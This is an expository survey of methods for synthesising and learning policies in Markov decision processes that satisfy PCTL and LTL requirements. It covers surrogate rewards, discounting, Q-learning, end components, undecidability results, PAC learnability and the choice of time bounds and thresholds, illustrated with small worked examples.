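# Learning policies that satisfy probabilistic temporal-logic requirements: surrogate rewards, product automata and estimated models

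## Markov decision processes, temporal logic and learning from samples

Policy synthesis from temporal logic means finding a rule for choosing actions in a partly random system so that its runs meet a requirement written in logic. A typical requirement is that a robot reach its goal with probability at least 0.8, or that it return to its charger again and again. The problem comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) surveys the classical methods, which assume the system's probabilities are known and compute a policy from them.

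Often nobody knows those probabilities. A designer may have a warehouse robot, or a simulator of one, without knowing how often its wheels slip. Alur and colleagues, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describe reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, as effective in this case. Reinforcement learning normally maximises a numerical reward, but Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, argues that a task such as patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles is hard to express as a reward without distorting it. A formula is easier to write correctly, and someone can check the finished policy against it.

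### States, actions and policies

A labelled Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states $S$ with an initial state $s_0$, a finite set of actions $A$, and a transition function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It also has a set of atomic propositions, such as *goal* or *hazard*, and a labelling that lists the propositions true in each state. In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' example grid world, a robot that chooses "east" in one cell moves east with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. A path, or run, is an infinite sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before under some available action.

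A policy chooses the next action based on the states visited so far. It is memoryless if the choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines the run, so every event has a definite probability. The satisfaction probability of a formula $\varphi$ under a policy $\pi$, written $\Pr_\pi(s_0 \models \varphi)$, is the probability that a run from the initial state $s_0$ satisfies $\varphi$.

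The short/long example is a very small MDP that shows most of the difficulties. From the start, the action "short" leads in one step to an absorbing goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise to an absorbing trap. (A state is absorbing if no action leads out of it.) The action "long" takes ten steps. It leads through a chain of nine intermediate states with one action each, then to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the trap. The requirement is to reach the goal with probability at least 0.8, which only "long" meets. A policy that randomises at the start also meets it if it picks "long" with probability at least 2/3, but there is no reason to prefer this to always picking "long".

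### PCTL and LTL

Hansson and Jonsson (1994), in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*, wanted to state properties such as a 98% chance that service follows a request within two seconds. Their logic is now known as PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic. Its formulas are true or false of a state. Write $a$ for an atomic proposition, $p$ for a threshold between 0 and 1, and $\bowtie$ for one of $<, \le, \ge, >$. The core of the syntax is then

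$$\phi ::= a \mid \neg\phi \mid \phi_1\wedge\phi_2 \mid \mathsf{P}_{\bowtie p}[\psi], \qquad \psi ::= \mathsf{X}\,\phi \mid \phi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\phi_2 \mid \phi_1\,\mathsf{U}^{\le k}\,\phi_2.$$

The formulas $\psi$ describe runs:

- $\mathsf{X}\,\phi$ ("next") is true if $\phi$ holds in the next state.
- $\phi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\phi_2$ ("until") is true if $\phi_2$ holds at some point and $\phi_1$ holds at every step before it.
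- $\phi_1\,\mathsf{U}^{\le k}\,\phi_2$ ("bounded until") adds that $\phi_2$ must hold by step $k$.

The formula $\mathsf{P}_{\bowtie p}[\psi]$ uses the probability operator to make a statement about runs into a statement about a state. It holds in a state if the probability that a run from that state satisfies $\psi$ stands in the relation $\bowtie$ to $p$. For example, "with probability at least 0.8, the robot reaches its goal within ten steps and touches no hazard on the way" is written $\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.8}[\neg\mathit{hazard}\ \mathsf{U}^{\le 10}\ \mathit{goal}]$. The formula $\mathsf{F}\,\phi$ ("eventually $\phi$") is shorthand for $\mathit{true}\ \mathsf{U}\ \phi$, so the requirement in the short/long example is $\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.8}[\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}]$.

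Hansson and Jonsson interpreted their formulas over Markov chains, which have no actions. In an MDP the probability depends on the policy, so the formula is ambiguous unless it specifies which policies it covers. Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish verification, where the bound must hold under all policies, from synthesis, where the task is to find one policy under which it holds. In the small example, $\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.8}[\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}]$ fails verification because "short" reaches the goal with probability only 0.6, but synthesis succeeds. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) removes the ambiguity by writing $\mathsf{P}^{\max}$ or $\mathsf{P}^{\min}$ for the largest or smallest probability that any policy attains, which are 0.9 and 0.6 in the example. A time bound can also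 change the answer. No policy reaches the goal within nine steps with probability at least 0.8, but "long" does so within ten.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has the same "next" and "until" but no probabilities. Its formulas are true or false of a single infinite run, and the temporal operators nest freely:

$$\varphi ::= \mathit{true} \mid a \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2 \mid \mathsf{X}\,\varphi \mid \varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2.$$

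A run $\sigma$ satisfies $a$ if its first state has the label $a$. It satisfies $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$ if the suffix starting at some position $i$ satisfies $\varphi_2$ and the suffix starting at each earlier position satisfies $\varphi_1$. "Eventually" is the same abbreviation as before, and "always" is $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi = \neg\mathsf{F}\,\neg\varphi$. The formula $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{charger}$ requires the robot to visit the charger again and again, because at every point of the run it must either be at the charger or visit it later. Swapping the operators gives $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{charger}$, which requires the robot to stay at the charger forever from some point on.

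Unlike most rewards, these formulas do not depend on how frequently something happens. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that always makes progress on the formula every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of failing altogether but otherwise makes progress at every step. The first policy is better for LTL, but a learner that counts rewards per step would choose the second.

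An LTL formula contains no threshold, so the natural task is to maximise the probability of satisfying it. Shao gives this as one reason for choosing LTL in reinforcement learning, which already involves maximising an objective. Maximising also shows whether a single requirement of the form "at least $p$" can be met, because if the best policy falls short of $p$, no policy reaches it. But the best policy may need memory. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a charger at one end and a loading bay at the other, and must visit both infinitely often. A memoryless deterministic policy turns the same way every time the robot is in the middle, so it can never alternate between the two ends. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that a memoryless deterministic policy is always enough for plain reachability, as in the short/long example.

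### Value iteration and discounting

When the transition probabilities are known, the largest probability of reaching the goal satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors. Write $V(s)$ for that probability. Then $V$ is 1 at the goal, 0 in the trap, and elsewhere

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

Value iteration starts from $V=1$ at the goal and $V=0$ everywhere else, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. After $k$ rounds, the result is exactly the largest probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps, so the same recursion also computes bounded-until probabilities. In the short/long example, the value of the start state rises to 0.6 after one round because "short" reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.6. It stays at 0.6 for eight more rounds while the value 0.9 moves back along the chain one state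 at a time, then rises to 0.9 in the tenth round. Someone who watched only the start state and stopped at round five would therefore choose "short".

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the expected discounted return instead. For rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, this return is $\sum_i \gamma^i r_i$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. It also makes the Bellman update a contraction, meaning that each update multiplies the distance to the solution by at most $\gamma$, so there is exactly one solution and repeated updates converge to it.

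Discounting makes early success count for more than late success. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward of 1 for reaching the goal becomes $\gamma^k$ for a run that first gets there at step $k$. "Short" is therefore worth $0.6\gamma$ and "long" $0.9\gamma^{10}$. At $\gamma=0.9$ these are 0.54 and about 0.31, so the learner picks "short", which violates the requirement. It prefers "long" only when $\gamma$ exceeds $(2/3)^{1/9}$, roughly 0.956. Even then, the value is not the satisfaction probability. At $\gamma=0.98$ the learner correctly picks "long", but its value is about 0.74, so comparing that value with the required 0.8 would lead one to reject a policy that meets the requirement.

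### Q-learning

Value iteration needs $P$. Q-learning, which Royal Holloway, the University of London college, traces to the doctoral thesis of its inventor, Watkins, needs only samples. It keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each observed step from $s$ under action $a$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it applies the update

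$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far one sample moves the estimate. The learner commonly gathers samples with an ε-greedy rule, taking the action with the highest $Q$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. For discounted returns, the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks the step sizes at a suitable rate.

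For reachability, *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) drops both $r$ and $\gamma$ and holds $Q$ at 1 in the goal and at 0 in the trap. All other estimates start at 0, and the step size is $1/N$ at the $N$-th visit to a state-action pair, so the estimate for "short" is the fraction of attempts that have succeeded so far. If the first four attempts end in goal, trap, goal and goal, the estimate is successively 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

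"Long" is much slower to learn. In the first run that takes it, only the last state of the chain can get a nonzero value, in the second the state before it can too, and so on, so the estimate for "long" at the start stays at 0 until at least the tenth such run. "Short" will probably succeed within its first two or three attempts, and the ε-greedy rule then favours it while the estimate for "long" is still 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learner takes "long" in about one run in twenty, so the tenth attempt comes at around the 200th run. Chang and Bansal avoid much of this delay by storing each run and applying the updates in reverse order, which carries the value of a success back to the start in a single sweep.

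### End components and BSCCs

The short/long example is easier in one respect because every run ends. Many systems contain regions where a run can continue forever, and whether such a region is good or bad depends on the formula.

An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in them, such that no action in the set can lead out of it and those actions are enough to get from any of its states to any other. A maximal end component is one that no larger end component contains. End components matter because, as Hahn and colleagues recall, a run under any policy ends up in one with probability 1, and inside each end component some policy stays forever and, with probability 1, takes every one of its state-action pairs.

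Suppose two rooms, A and B, have a door between them. In A the only action is "cross", which leads to B. In B the controller can "cross" back to A or "leave", which leads to the goal or the trap with probability 0.5 each. Rooms A and B with the action "cross" form an end component. The goal and the trap are each a separate end component.

Whereas an end component describes what some policy could do for ever, a bottom strongly connected component (BSCC) describes what a particular memoryless policy will do for ever. It is a set of states that the run under that policy never leaves once inside and keeps revisiting. Under the policy "always cross", A and B together are a BSCC. Under "leave when in B" they are not, because the run gets out, and the only BSCCs are the goal and the trap. If the charger is in room A, "always cross" satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{charger}$ with probability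 1 and $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$ with probability 0.

End components can also give the undiscounted Bellman equations more than one solution. In the two rooms the equations are $V(A)=V(B)$ and $V(B)=\max\{V(A),\,0.5\}$. The true value is 0.5, but any common value from 0.5 to 1 solves them. Value iteration from 0 finds the true value. Q-learning that starts with every estimate at 1 does not, because each room's estimate for "cross" is updated from the other room's estimate. Both stay at 1, and the greedy policy crosses back and forth forever. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) warn of this failure in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Palasamudram and colleagues show the same effect for an algorithm that keeps a lower and an upper bound on each value. In their example, two non-goal states lead only to each other, so their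 bounds remain at 0 and 1, and the bounds at the initial state stall at 0.5 and 1. The standard remedy is to merge each maximal end component into one state that keeps only the exits. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, which a learner may also have to discover.

Undiscounted Q-learning converges when there are no such regions outside the terminal states. Tsitsiklis credits Watkins and Dayan with a 1992 convergence proof for undiscounted problems in which every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state. The short/long example is such a problem if the learner receives a reward of 1 on entering the goal and 0 otherwise. Chang and Bansal present their own result as the first convergence guarantee for model-free learning of reachability, under the condition that no end component contains a non-terminal state. Under this condition every policy ends in a terminal state, so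 the 1992 theorem appears to cover the same problems already. Their proof is new, with the expected time until the run ends playing the role of the discount factor, and their version of the algorithm needs far fewer samples than an earlier model-based method on standard benchmarks.

### Model-free and model-based learning

Q-learning is model-free, meaning it learns values from samples without storing estimates of the transition probabilities. A model-based learner counts how often action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$, divides by the number of times it tried $a$ in $s$, and computes a policy from these estimates. According to Chang and Bansal, the model-free learner stores on the order of $|S||A|$ numbers and the model-based learner on the order of $|S|^2|A|$. The quadratic figure is a worst case. In the short/long example, a table of the possible transitions outside the two absorbing states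 has 13 entries, while Q-learning stores 11 values. The gap becomes large only where single actions have many possible outcomes.

Authors use the label "model-free" inconsistently, so what a method stores is a better guide to its type. Wang and colleagues call their method model-free, but it stores a count for each observed triple of state, action and next state and estimates transition probabilities from the counts. Sadigh and colleagues also keep a table of transition frequencies in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), yet Hahn and colleagues describe that work as the first model-free attempt on the problem.

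### The routes from requirement to policy

Wang and colleagues compute confidence bounds on the probability in a PCTL formula without using a reward. Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues construct a surrogate reward, a numerical reward whose maximisation also maximises the satisfaction probability, exactly or approximately, and maximise it with a standard algorithm such as Q-learning. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), by Alur and colleagues, studies a discounted version of LTL, which changes the meaning of the formula to make learning easier. Palasamudram and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities first and then analyse the estimated MDP.

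Surrogate rewards and product automata are complementary. A reward that depends only on a robot's current state cannot express whether the robot has already been to the loading bay. For LTL under its standard meaning, researchers therefore usually translate the formula into an automaton that tracks progress, pair each system state with an automaton state to form a product MDP, and define the reward on the pairs. Wang and colleagues describe surrogate rewards for the standard semantics this way, and Shao reports that most existing approaches to LTL learn inside a product. Model estimation also fits this scheme, as Sadigh and colleagues define their reward on the product and keep transition frequencies as well.

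## Choosing a requirement that can be solved and learned

All of these methods start from a formula, and the choice of formula limits what they can achieve. For some PCTL formulas, no algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable policy exists, even if it knows the transition probabilities. A solver that knows these probabilities can handle LTL formulas, but for most of them, no number of samples fixed in advance guarantees a good policy when the probabilities are unknown.

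### One policy per operator, or one for the whole formula

Suppose that in state $s$ the action α leads to an absorbing state labelled $a$, and the action β leads to an absorbing state labelled $b$. The requirement is

$$\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.9}[\mathsf{X}\,a]\ \wedge\ \mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.9}[\mathsf{X}\,b].$$

Always choosing α meets the first half of the requirement with certainty, as always choosing β does for the second half, but no policy meets both. A policy that picks α with probability $x$ reaches $a$ next with probability $x$ and $b$ with probability $1-x$. Thresholds $p$ and $q$ are therefore compatible only if $p+q\le 1$, and here they add up to 1.8. If both thresholds are 0.5, the only solution is $x=1/2$, so the policy must randomize. A deterministic policy fails because it has $x=0$ or $x=1$.

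Whether the original formula is true in $s$ depends on whether its probability operators can use different policies. Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022) explain in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* that model checking associates a policy with each probability operator, while synthesis fixes a single policy for all of them. The $\mathsf{P}^{\max}$ notation of Wang and colleagues gives the first reading. Both maxima in the example are 1, so the formula with $\mathsf{P}^{\max}$ in both places is true in $s$, even though no controller can do what it seems to require. The two readings agree when a formula has only one probability operator, because it is then enough to check a policy that attains the maximum probability (or the minimum, for an upper bound).

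Randomness cannot always replace memory. Suppose the corridor between the charger and the loading bay has three cells, the robot starts in the middle, and from either end the only move is back. It must reach each end within three steps with probability at least 0.9. A policy with memory can do this by going to the charger, coming back, and reaching the bay on the third step. A memoryless policy turns towards the charger with the same probability $x$ on every visit to the middle. It reaches the charger in time with probability $1-(1-x)^2$ and the bay with probability $1-x^2$. The smaller of these is at most 0.75, attained at $x=1/2$. Bordais and colleagues cite an earlier proof that synthesis can require both memory and randomness even for simple formulas like this one, with time bounds on every operator and no nesting.

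### What is known about PCTL synthesis

The difficulty of finding a single policy depends on which policies the designer allows. The table gives the results that Bordais and colleagues prove or collect for PCTL extended with linear comparisons, such as "reaching a good state is at least twice as likely as reaching a bad one". In the middle column, a time-bounded formula must hold at every point of every run. For example, the robot must always have a probability of at least 0.95 of reaching a good state within five steps.

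| Policies allowed | Time-bounded operators only | Time-bounded formula enforced at every point | Full logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, deterministic | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Memoryless, randomised | in PSPACE | in PSPACE | in EXPTIME |
| With memory, deterministic | PSPACE-complete | in 2EXPTIME | undecidable |
| With memory, randomised | in EXPSPACE | undecidable | undecidable |

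PSPACE and EXPSPACE stand for polynomial and exponential memory, and EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME for exponential and doubly exponential time. The first row concerns memoryless deterministic policies. Such a policy is a finite table with one action per state, so an algorithm can guess the table and check the formula on the resulting Markov chain. There are up to $|A|^{|S|}$ such tables, and no known method always avoids searching a large share of them.

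A policy with memory can behave differently after every possible history, so there is no finite list of policies to search. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm halts with the right answer on every MDP and formula. For the full logic, even a procedure that has to halt only when a policy exists is impossible. In the middle column, the problem is decidable for deterministic policies but not for randomised ones. Within a fixed number of steps, a deterministic policy has only finitely many ways to act, while a randomised one can choose from a continuum of probabilities. Bordais and colleagues prove the undecidability by encoding a two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose halting problem is known to be undecidable.

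For ordinary PCTL, without the linear comparisons, the sources agree less than the table suggests. Bordais and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that the problem is highly undecidable for policies with memory, randomised or not. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) also calls it undecidable in the introduction, but its table of results lists the randomised case as unknown. The undecidability of the deterministic case is not in dispute. Allowing only the thresholds 0 and 1 restores decidability, but the requirement can then express "almost surely" and "possibly", not "with probability at least 0.8".

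Learning from samples cannot remove these limits. Anyone who knows an MDP can simulate it, so a learner that always halted with a reliable answer could also be used to solve the problem when the probabilities are known.

### Continuing PCTL

Ohlmann and colleagues look for a fragment of PCTL that keeps nested probability operators and still allows an algorithm to find one policy for the whole formula. Their fragment, Continuing PCTL, has the grammar

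$$\Phi ::= a \mid \neg a \mid \Phi_1\wedge\Phi_2 \mid \mathsf{P}_{\ge q}[\varphi], \qquad \varphi ::= \Phi_1\,\mathsf{W}\,(\Phi_1\wedge\Phi_2).$$

The operator $\mathsf{W}$, "weak until", works like $\mathsf{U}$, except that a run can also satisfy it by keeping $\Phi_1$ true forever. "Always $\Phi_1$" is the special case in which $\Phi_2$ is false. The grammar has no "or", no "next" and no ordinary "until", so its formulas can require a robot to stay safe but not to reach a destination. $\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.8}[\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}]$ is therefore outside the fragment. In the short/long example, though, every run ends in the goal or the trap, so $\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.8}[\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{trap}]$, which is in the fragment, expresses the same requirement.

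Nested probability operators can express requirements that a single probability cannot. Ohlmann and colleagues consider the formula $\mathsf{P}_{\ge 7/12}[\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{P}_{\ge 7/12}[\mathsf{G}\,\neg a]]$, which requires the run to stay, with probability at least 7/12, in states from which the chance of avoiding $a$ is at least 7/12. In their example, the policy that is best at avoiding $a$ succeeds with probability 3/4, but it fails the formula because half of its runs pass through a state where that chance is below 7/12. Another policy is worse at avoiding $a$ but satisfies the formula because it keeps two thirds of its runs out of such states.

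Their algorithm, CPCTL-VI, is a form of value iteration that keeps a set of vectors for each state instead of a single number. Each vector has one entry for each path formula, and the entries are probabilities that one policy can guarantee together. (It also has a 0/1 mark for each state formula.) A set is necessary because formulas compete. In the α/β example, the vectors $(x,1-x)$ are all achievable and none is better than another in both entries. The algorithm works as follows:

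1. It starts with entries of 1 for the path formulas that some policy can secure outright by staying forever in states with the right labels, and 0 for the rest.
2. To update a state, it considers every distribution over actions together with one vector from each successor. The new entry for $\Phi_1\,\mathsf{W}\,(\Phi_1\wedge\Phi_2)$ is 0 if $\Phi_1$ fails in the state, 1 if both formulas hold, and otherwise the average of the successors' entries, weighted by their probabilities.
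3. It discards every vector that another one matches or beats in all entries.
4. It stops when a vector at the initial state meets all the outer thresholds.

The resulting policy uses the current vector as its memory. It draws an action from the distribution stored with that vector, then switches to the vector chosen for the successor it reaches.

Ohlmann and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that every vector it produces can be achieved by some policy. They also prove that it finds a policy after finitely many rounds if the formula would still be satisfiable with every threshold raised slightly. This slack is needed because value iteration may approach a probability from below without ever reaching it. With both thresholds at 0.5, the α/β requirement can be written in the fragment as $\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.5}[\mathsf{G}\,\neg b]\wedge\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.5}[\mathsf{G}\,\neg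 a]$. It has no slack, so the guarantee of finding a policy does not cover it, although one round of updates happens to find the fair-coin policy. If no policy satisfies the formula, the published algorithm runs forever, so it cannot establish that no such policy exists.

The experiments use two grid worlds, of 7×7 and 9×10 cells, with unsafe borders, a central wall and unevenly slippery ground. The robot should maximise its probability of always staying in cells from which the chance of avoiding danger on the way to the goal is at least 0.6. In the smaller grid, the best policy takes the right-hand corridor. The average risk of ending in an unsafe cell is higher there than in the left-hand corridor, but the robot is less likely to enter a cell from which the danger is high. Ohlmann and colleagues do not compare CPCTL-VI with other algorithms because, to their knowledge, no other algorithm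 solves this fragment. The experiments show that the method runs on two small grids, but not how the vector sets grow in larger systems.

### Maximising a reward under a PCTL constraint

A designer may want a robot to finish its work quickly while obeying a rule. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) represent the work as an ordinary discounted reward and the rule as an obligation in a deontic logic, which describes what an agent ought to do. The content of the obligation is a PCTL formula of the form $\mathsf{P}_{\ge\lambda}[\Phi\,\mathsf{U}\,\Psi]$. They look for a policy with the highest reward among the memoryless deterministic policies that satisfy the formula.

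Their algorithm first maximises the probability of $\Phi\,\mathsf{U}\,\Psi$ to find a policy that satisfies the rule. It then goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it computes the satisfaction probabilities under the current policy, keeps the actions whose successors have an average satisfaction probability of at least $\lambda$, and switches to the most rewarding of these if that improves the reward. Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that this process ends in a policy that satisfies the rule and that no permitted change in a single state can improve.

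The proof that each change preserves the rule seems to have a gap, because the test uses probabilities from before the change. Suppose a state has an action "go" that leads straight to the goal and an action "wait" that stays put, and the robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.8. The state's satisfaction probability is 1 under "go". "Wait" leads back to the same state, so it also scores 1 and passes the test. If the state gives a reward and the goal does not, the algorithm switches to "wait", and the robot never reaches the goal. The algorithm would close the gap if it recomputed the probability at the initial state after each proposed change and rejected the change if the result was below $\lambda$.

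Allowing only deterministic policies can also lower the achievable reward. If "short" earns more reward than "long" in the short/long example, the best policy that reaches the goal with probability at least 0.8 takes "long" with probability 2/3, but a deterministic policy has to take it every time to meet the requirement.

Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on a four-state MDP and a six-state MDP. On the smaller MDP it found the best deterministic policy for both formulas they tried, but on the larger one it got stuck in a worse policy both times. Adding random changes helped somewhat. For the rule "avoid the hazard until reaching the second goal, with probability at least 0.85", the best setting reached the optimum in 42 of 100 runs.

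### Which LTL formulas can be learned

Both of these methods use known transition probabilities, whereas a learner has only samples. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee gives, in advance, a number of samples $N$ after which the policy's satisfaction probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) require $N$ to be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, $|S|$ and $|A|$ and to work for every MDP. They prove that an LTL formula has such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary.

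A formula is finitary if there is a number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. For example, "reach the goal within ten steps" is finitary. $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$ is not, because however large $H$ is, a run that has not reached the goal in $H$ steps may still reach it later. $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{hazard}$ and $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{charger}$ are not finitary either.

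For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues add progress on the formula to the state and reduce the problem to maximising a reward over a fixed number of steps, for which a sample bound already exists. For all other formulas, they construct pairs of MDPs that a learner cannot reliably tell apart.

The simplest pair of MDPs uses the formula $\mathsf{F}\,h$, "eventually $h$". Both have a starting state $g$, two absorbing states $h$ and $q$, and two actions. In the first MDP, action $a_1$ moves from $g$ to $h$ with probability $p$ and otherwise stays in $g$, while $a_2$ moves from $g$ to $q$ with probability $p$ and otherwise stays in $g$. In the second MDP, the two actions swap roles. In either MDP, always taking the action that can lead to $h$ reaches it with probability 1 for any $p > 0$, while always taking the other action reaches it with probability 0.

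Until a sample leaves $g$, the data look the same in both MDPs. A policy that is good in one is bad in the other, so for $\varepsilon<1/2$ the learner has at most an even chance of being right in at least one of them. All $N$ samples stay in $g$ with probability at least $(1-p)^N$. The learner therefore fails in one of the MDPs with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$, and keeping this below $\delta$ requires

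$$N \ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$ the bound is 230 samples at $p=0.01$ and about 23,000 at $p=0.0001$. It grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, although every MDP has three states and two actions. No formula for $N$ that leaves out $p$ can therefore be right for all of these MDPs, even if the learner can sample any action in any state without having to get there first.

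Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every non-finitary formula. They prove that each such formula has a run that repeats a loop forever, where a detour after any number of repetitions can change whether the run satisfies the formula. For example, the run that stays in $g$ forever violates $\mathsf{F}\,h$, but moving to $h$ at any time would satisfy it. The same run satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\neg q$, but moving to $q$ at any time would violate it. They then place the run's labels on the states of a similar pair of MDPs.

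Over an infinite horizon, a transition too rare to appear in the data can reduce the probability of satisfying a requirement from 1 to 0. Suppose a robot can settle in either of two docks, both labelled as the goal, and must then stay in the goal forever. In dock A it always stays. In dock B it slips out with probability 0.0001 at each step and cannot return. After 10,000 trials in dock B, the probability that the learner has never seen a slip is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.37, and in that case the data for the two docks look the same. But the robot stays forever with probability 1 in dock A and 0 in dock B, because a slip is almost sure to happen eventually. If the robot only has to stay for 100 steps, dock B succeeds with probability about 0.99, so choosing it instead of dock A lowers the probability of success by only about 0.01.

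Yang and colleagues also measured the effect on learning algorithms by Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues. On the MDPs for $\mathsf{F}\,h$, they lowered $p$ in steps from 0.1 to 0.001 and ran each algorithm repeatedly with between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each value of $p$, the share of runs that ended in a near-optimal policy rose from about 0 to about 1 as the number of samples increased. The number of samples needed for a share of 0.9 grew sharply as $p$ fell, and a second test problem led to the same conclusion. A user who does not know $p$ therefore cannot tell how many samples are needed for a given share.

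The theorem rules out a stopping time that is fixed in advance and safe for every MDP. It leaves open whether learning succeeds on a particular system and whether a learner can converge to the best policy in the limit. A learner can still report an interval for the satisfaction probability when its time runs out, although Yang and colleagues note that the interval may be uninformative. The theorem does not cover discounted LTL.

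### Discounted rewards do not preserve near-optimality

PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alur and colleagues, shows that translating a formula into such a reward and applying one of these algorithms cannot, in general, give a PAC guarantee for the formula. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, so the translation would have to be correct for every possible set of them.

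They prove two negative results. The first is that, if the translation leaves the MDP unchanged, some LTL formulas have no discounted reward that always yields the right optimal policies, even if the reward function has an internal state that depends on the history. The second covers translations that also alter the MDP, as long as the learner can simulate the altered version using samples from the original. Even then, no translation of reachability or safety into discounted rewards guarantees that a policy with a nearly optimal reward also has a nearly optimal satisfaction probability.

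The docks make the second result concrete. Pay a reward of $1-\gamma$ for each step in a dock, so that staying forever is worth 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, dock B is worth

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\,(1-0.0001)}\ \approx\ 0.99.$$

The best policy for this reward still chooses dock A. But a policy that chooses dock B has a return within 0.01 of the best and satisfies the requirement with probability 0. The two returns differ clearly only if $1-\gamma$ is well below 0.0001, and that number is not available to the learner. In general, a tiny change in the transition probabilities affects a discounted return only slightly, but it can move the probability of an infinite-horizon event from 1 to 0.

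Weaker translations are still possible. A reward may be correct for every discount factor close enough to 1, where how close depends on the unknown MDP. The *Framework* counts several published methods in this category. They can work well in practice, but users must choose the discount factor without knowing whether it is high enough.

### Choosing the horizon and the threshold

A formula with one probability operator and a time bound avoids most of these problems. The two readings agree, the best policy is easy to compute once the probabilities are available, and a PAC guarantee is possible. The designer then has to choose a time bound and a probability threshold, and both can change whether the requirement is achievable. In the short/long example, the best probability is 0.6 within five steps and 0.9 within ten, so a threshold of 0.8 is achievable within ten steps but not within five.

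A horizon based on the task, such as the length of a shift or the life of a battery, is better than one chosen because it is convenient to learn. For example, a patrol robot that must visit the charger again and again could instead be required to visit it at least once in every 50 steps of a 1,000-step shift. Adding a time bound makes a requirement to reach a goal stricter, since a policy that arrives within ten steps with probability 0.9 eventually arrives with at least that probability. But it makes a safety requirement weaker. A policy that keeps a robot in its dock for 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.99 may still let it leave with a probability of about 0.00001 per step, so the robot will almost certainly leave if it runs for long enough.

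A time bound also makes the right action depend on how many steps are left. With ten steps left at the start, "long" is right, but with nine left only "short" can succeed. Adding a step counter to the state lets the policy take this into account, but it can require up to one copy of each state for every step of the horizon.

The threshold should not lie too close to the highest probability that any policy can attain. Wang and colleagues assume that the two differ, because otherwise the samples would fall evenly on both sides of the threshold and no amount of data would be enough to decide whether a policy can meet it. A small gap also takes many samples to detect, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Telling a probability of 0.9 from a threshold of 0.89 takes roughly a hundred times as many samples as telling it from a threshold of 0.8.

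For requirements that need an infinite horizon, Palasamudram and colleagues list quantities that make PAC guarantees possible again if the learner knows them. These include the minimum transition probability, the mixing time (how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour) and the expected distance to the goal.

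## Testing a PCTL requirement with confidence bounds and no automaton

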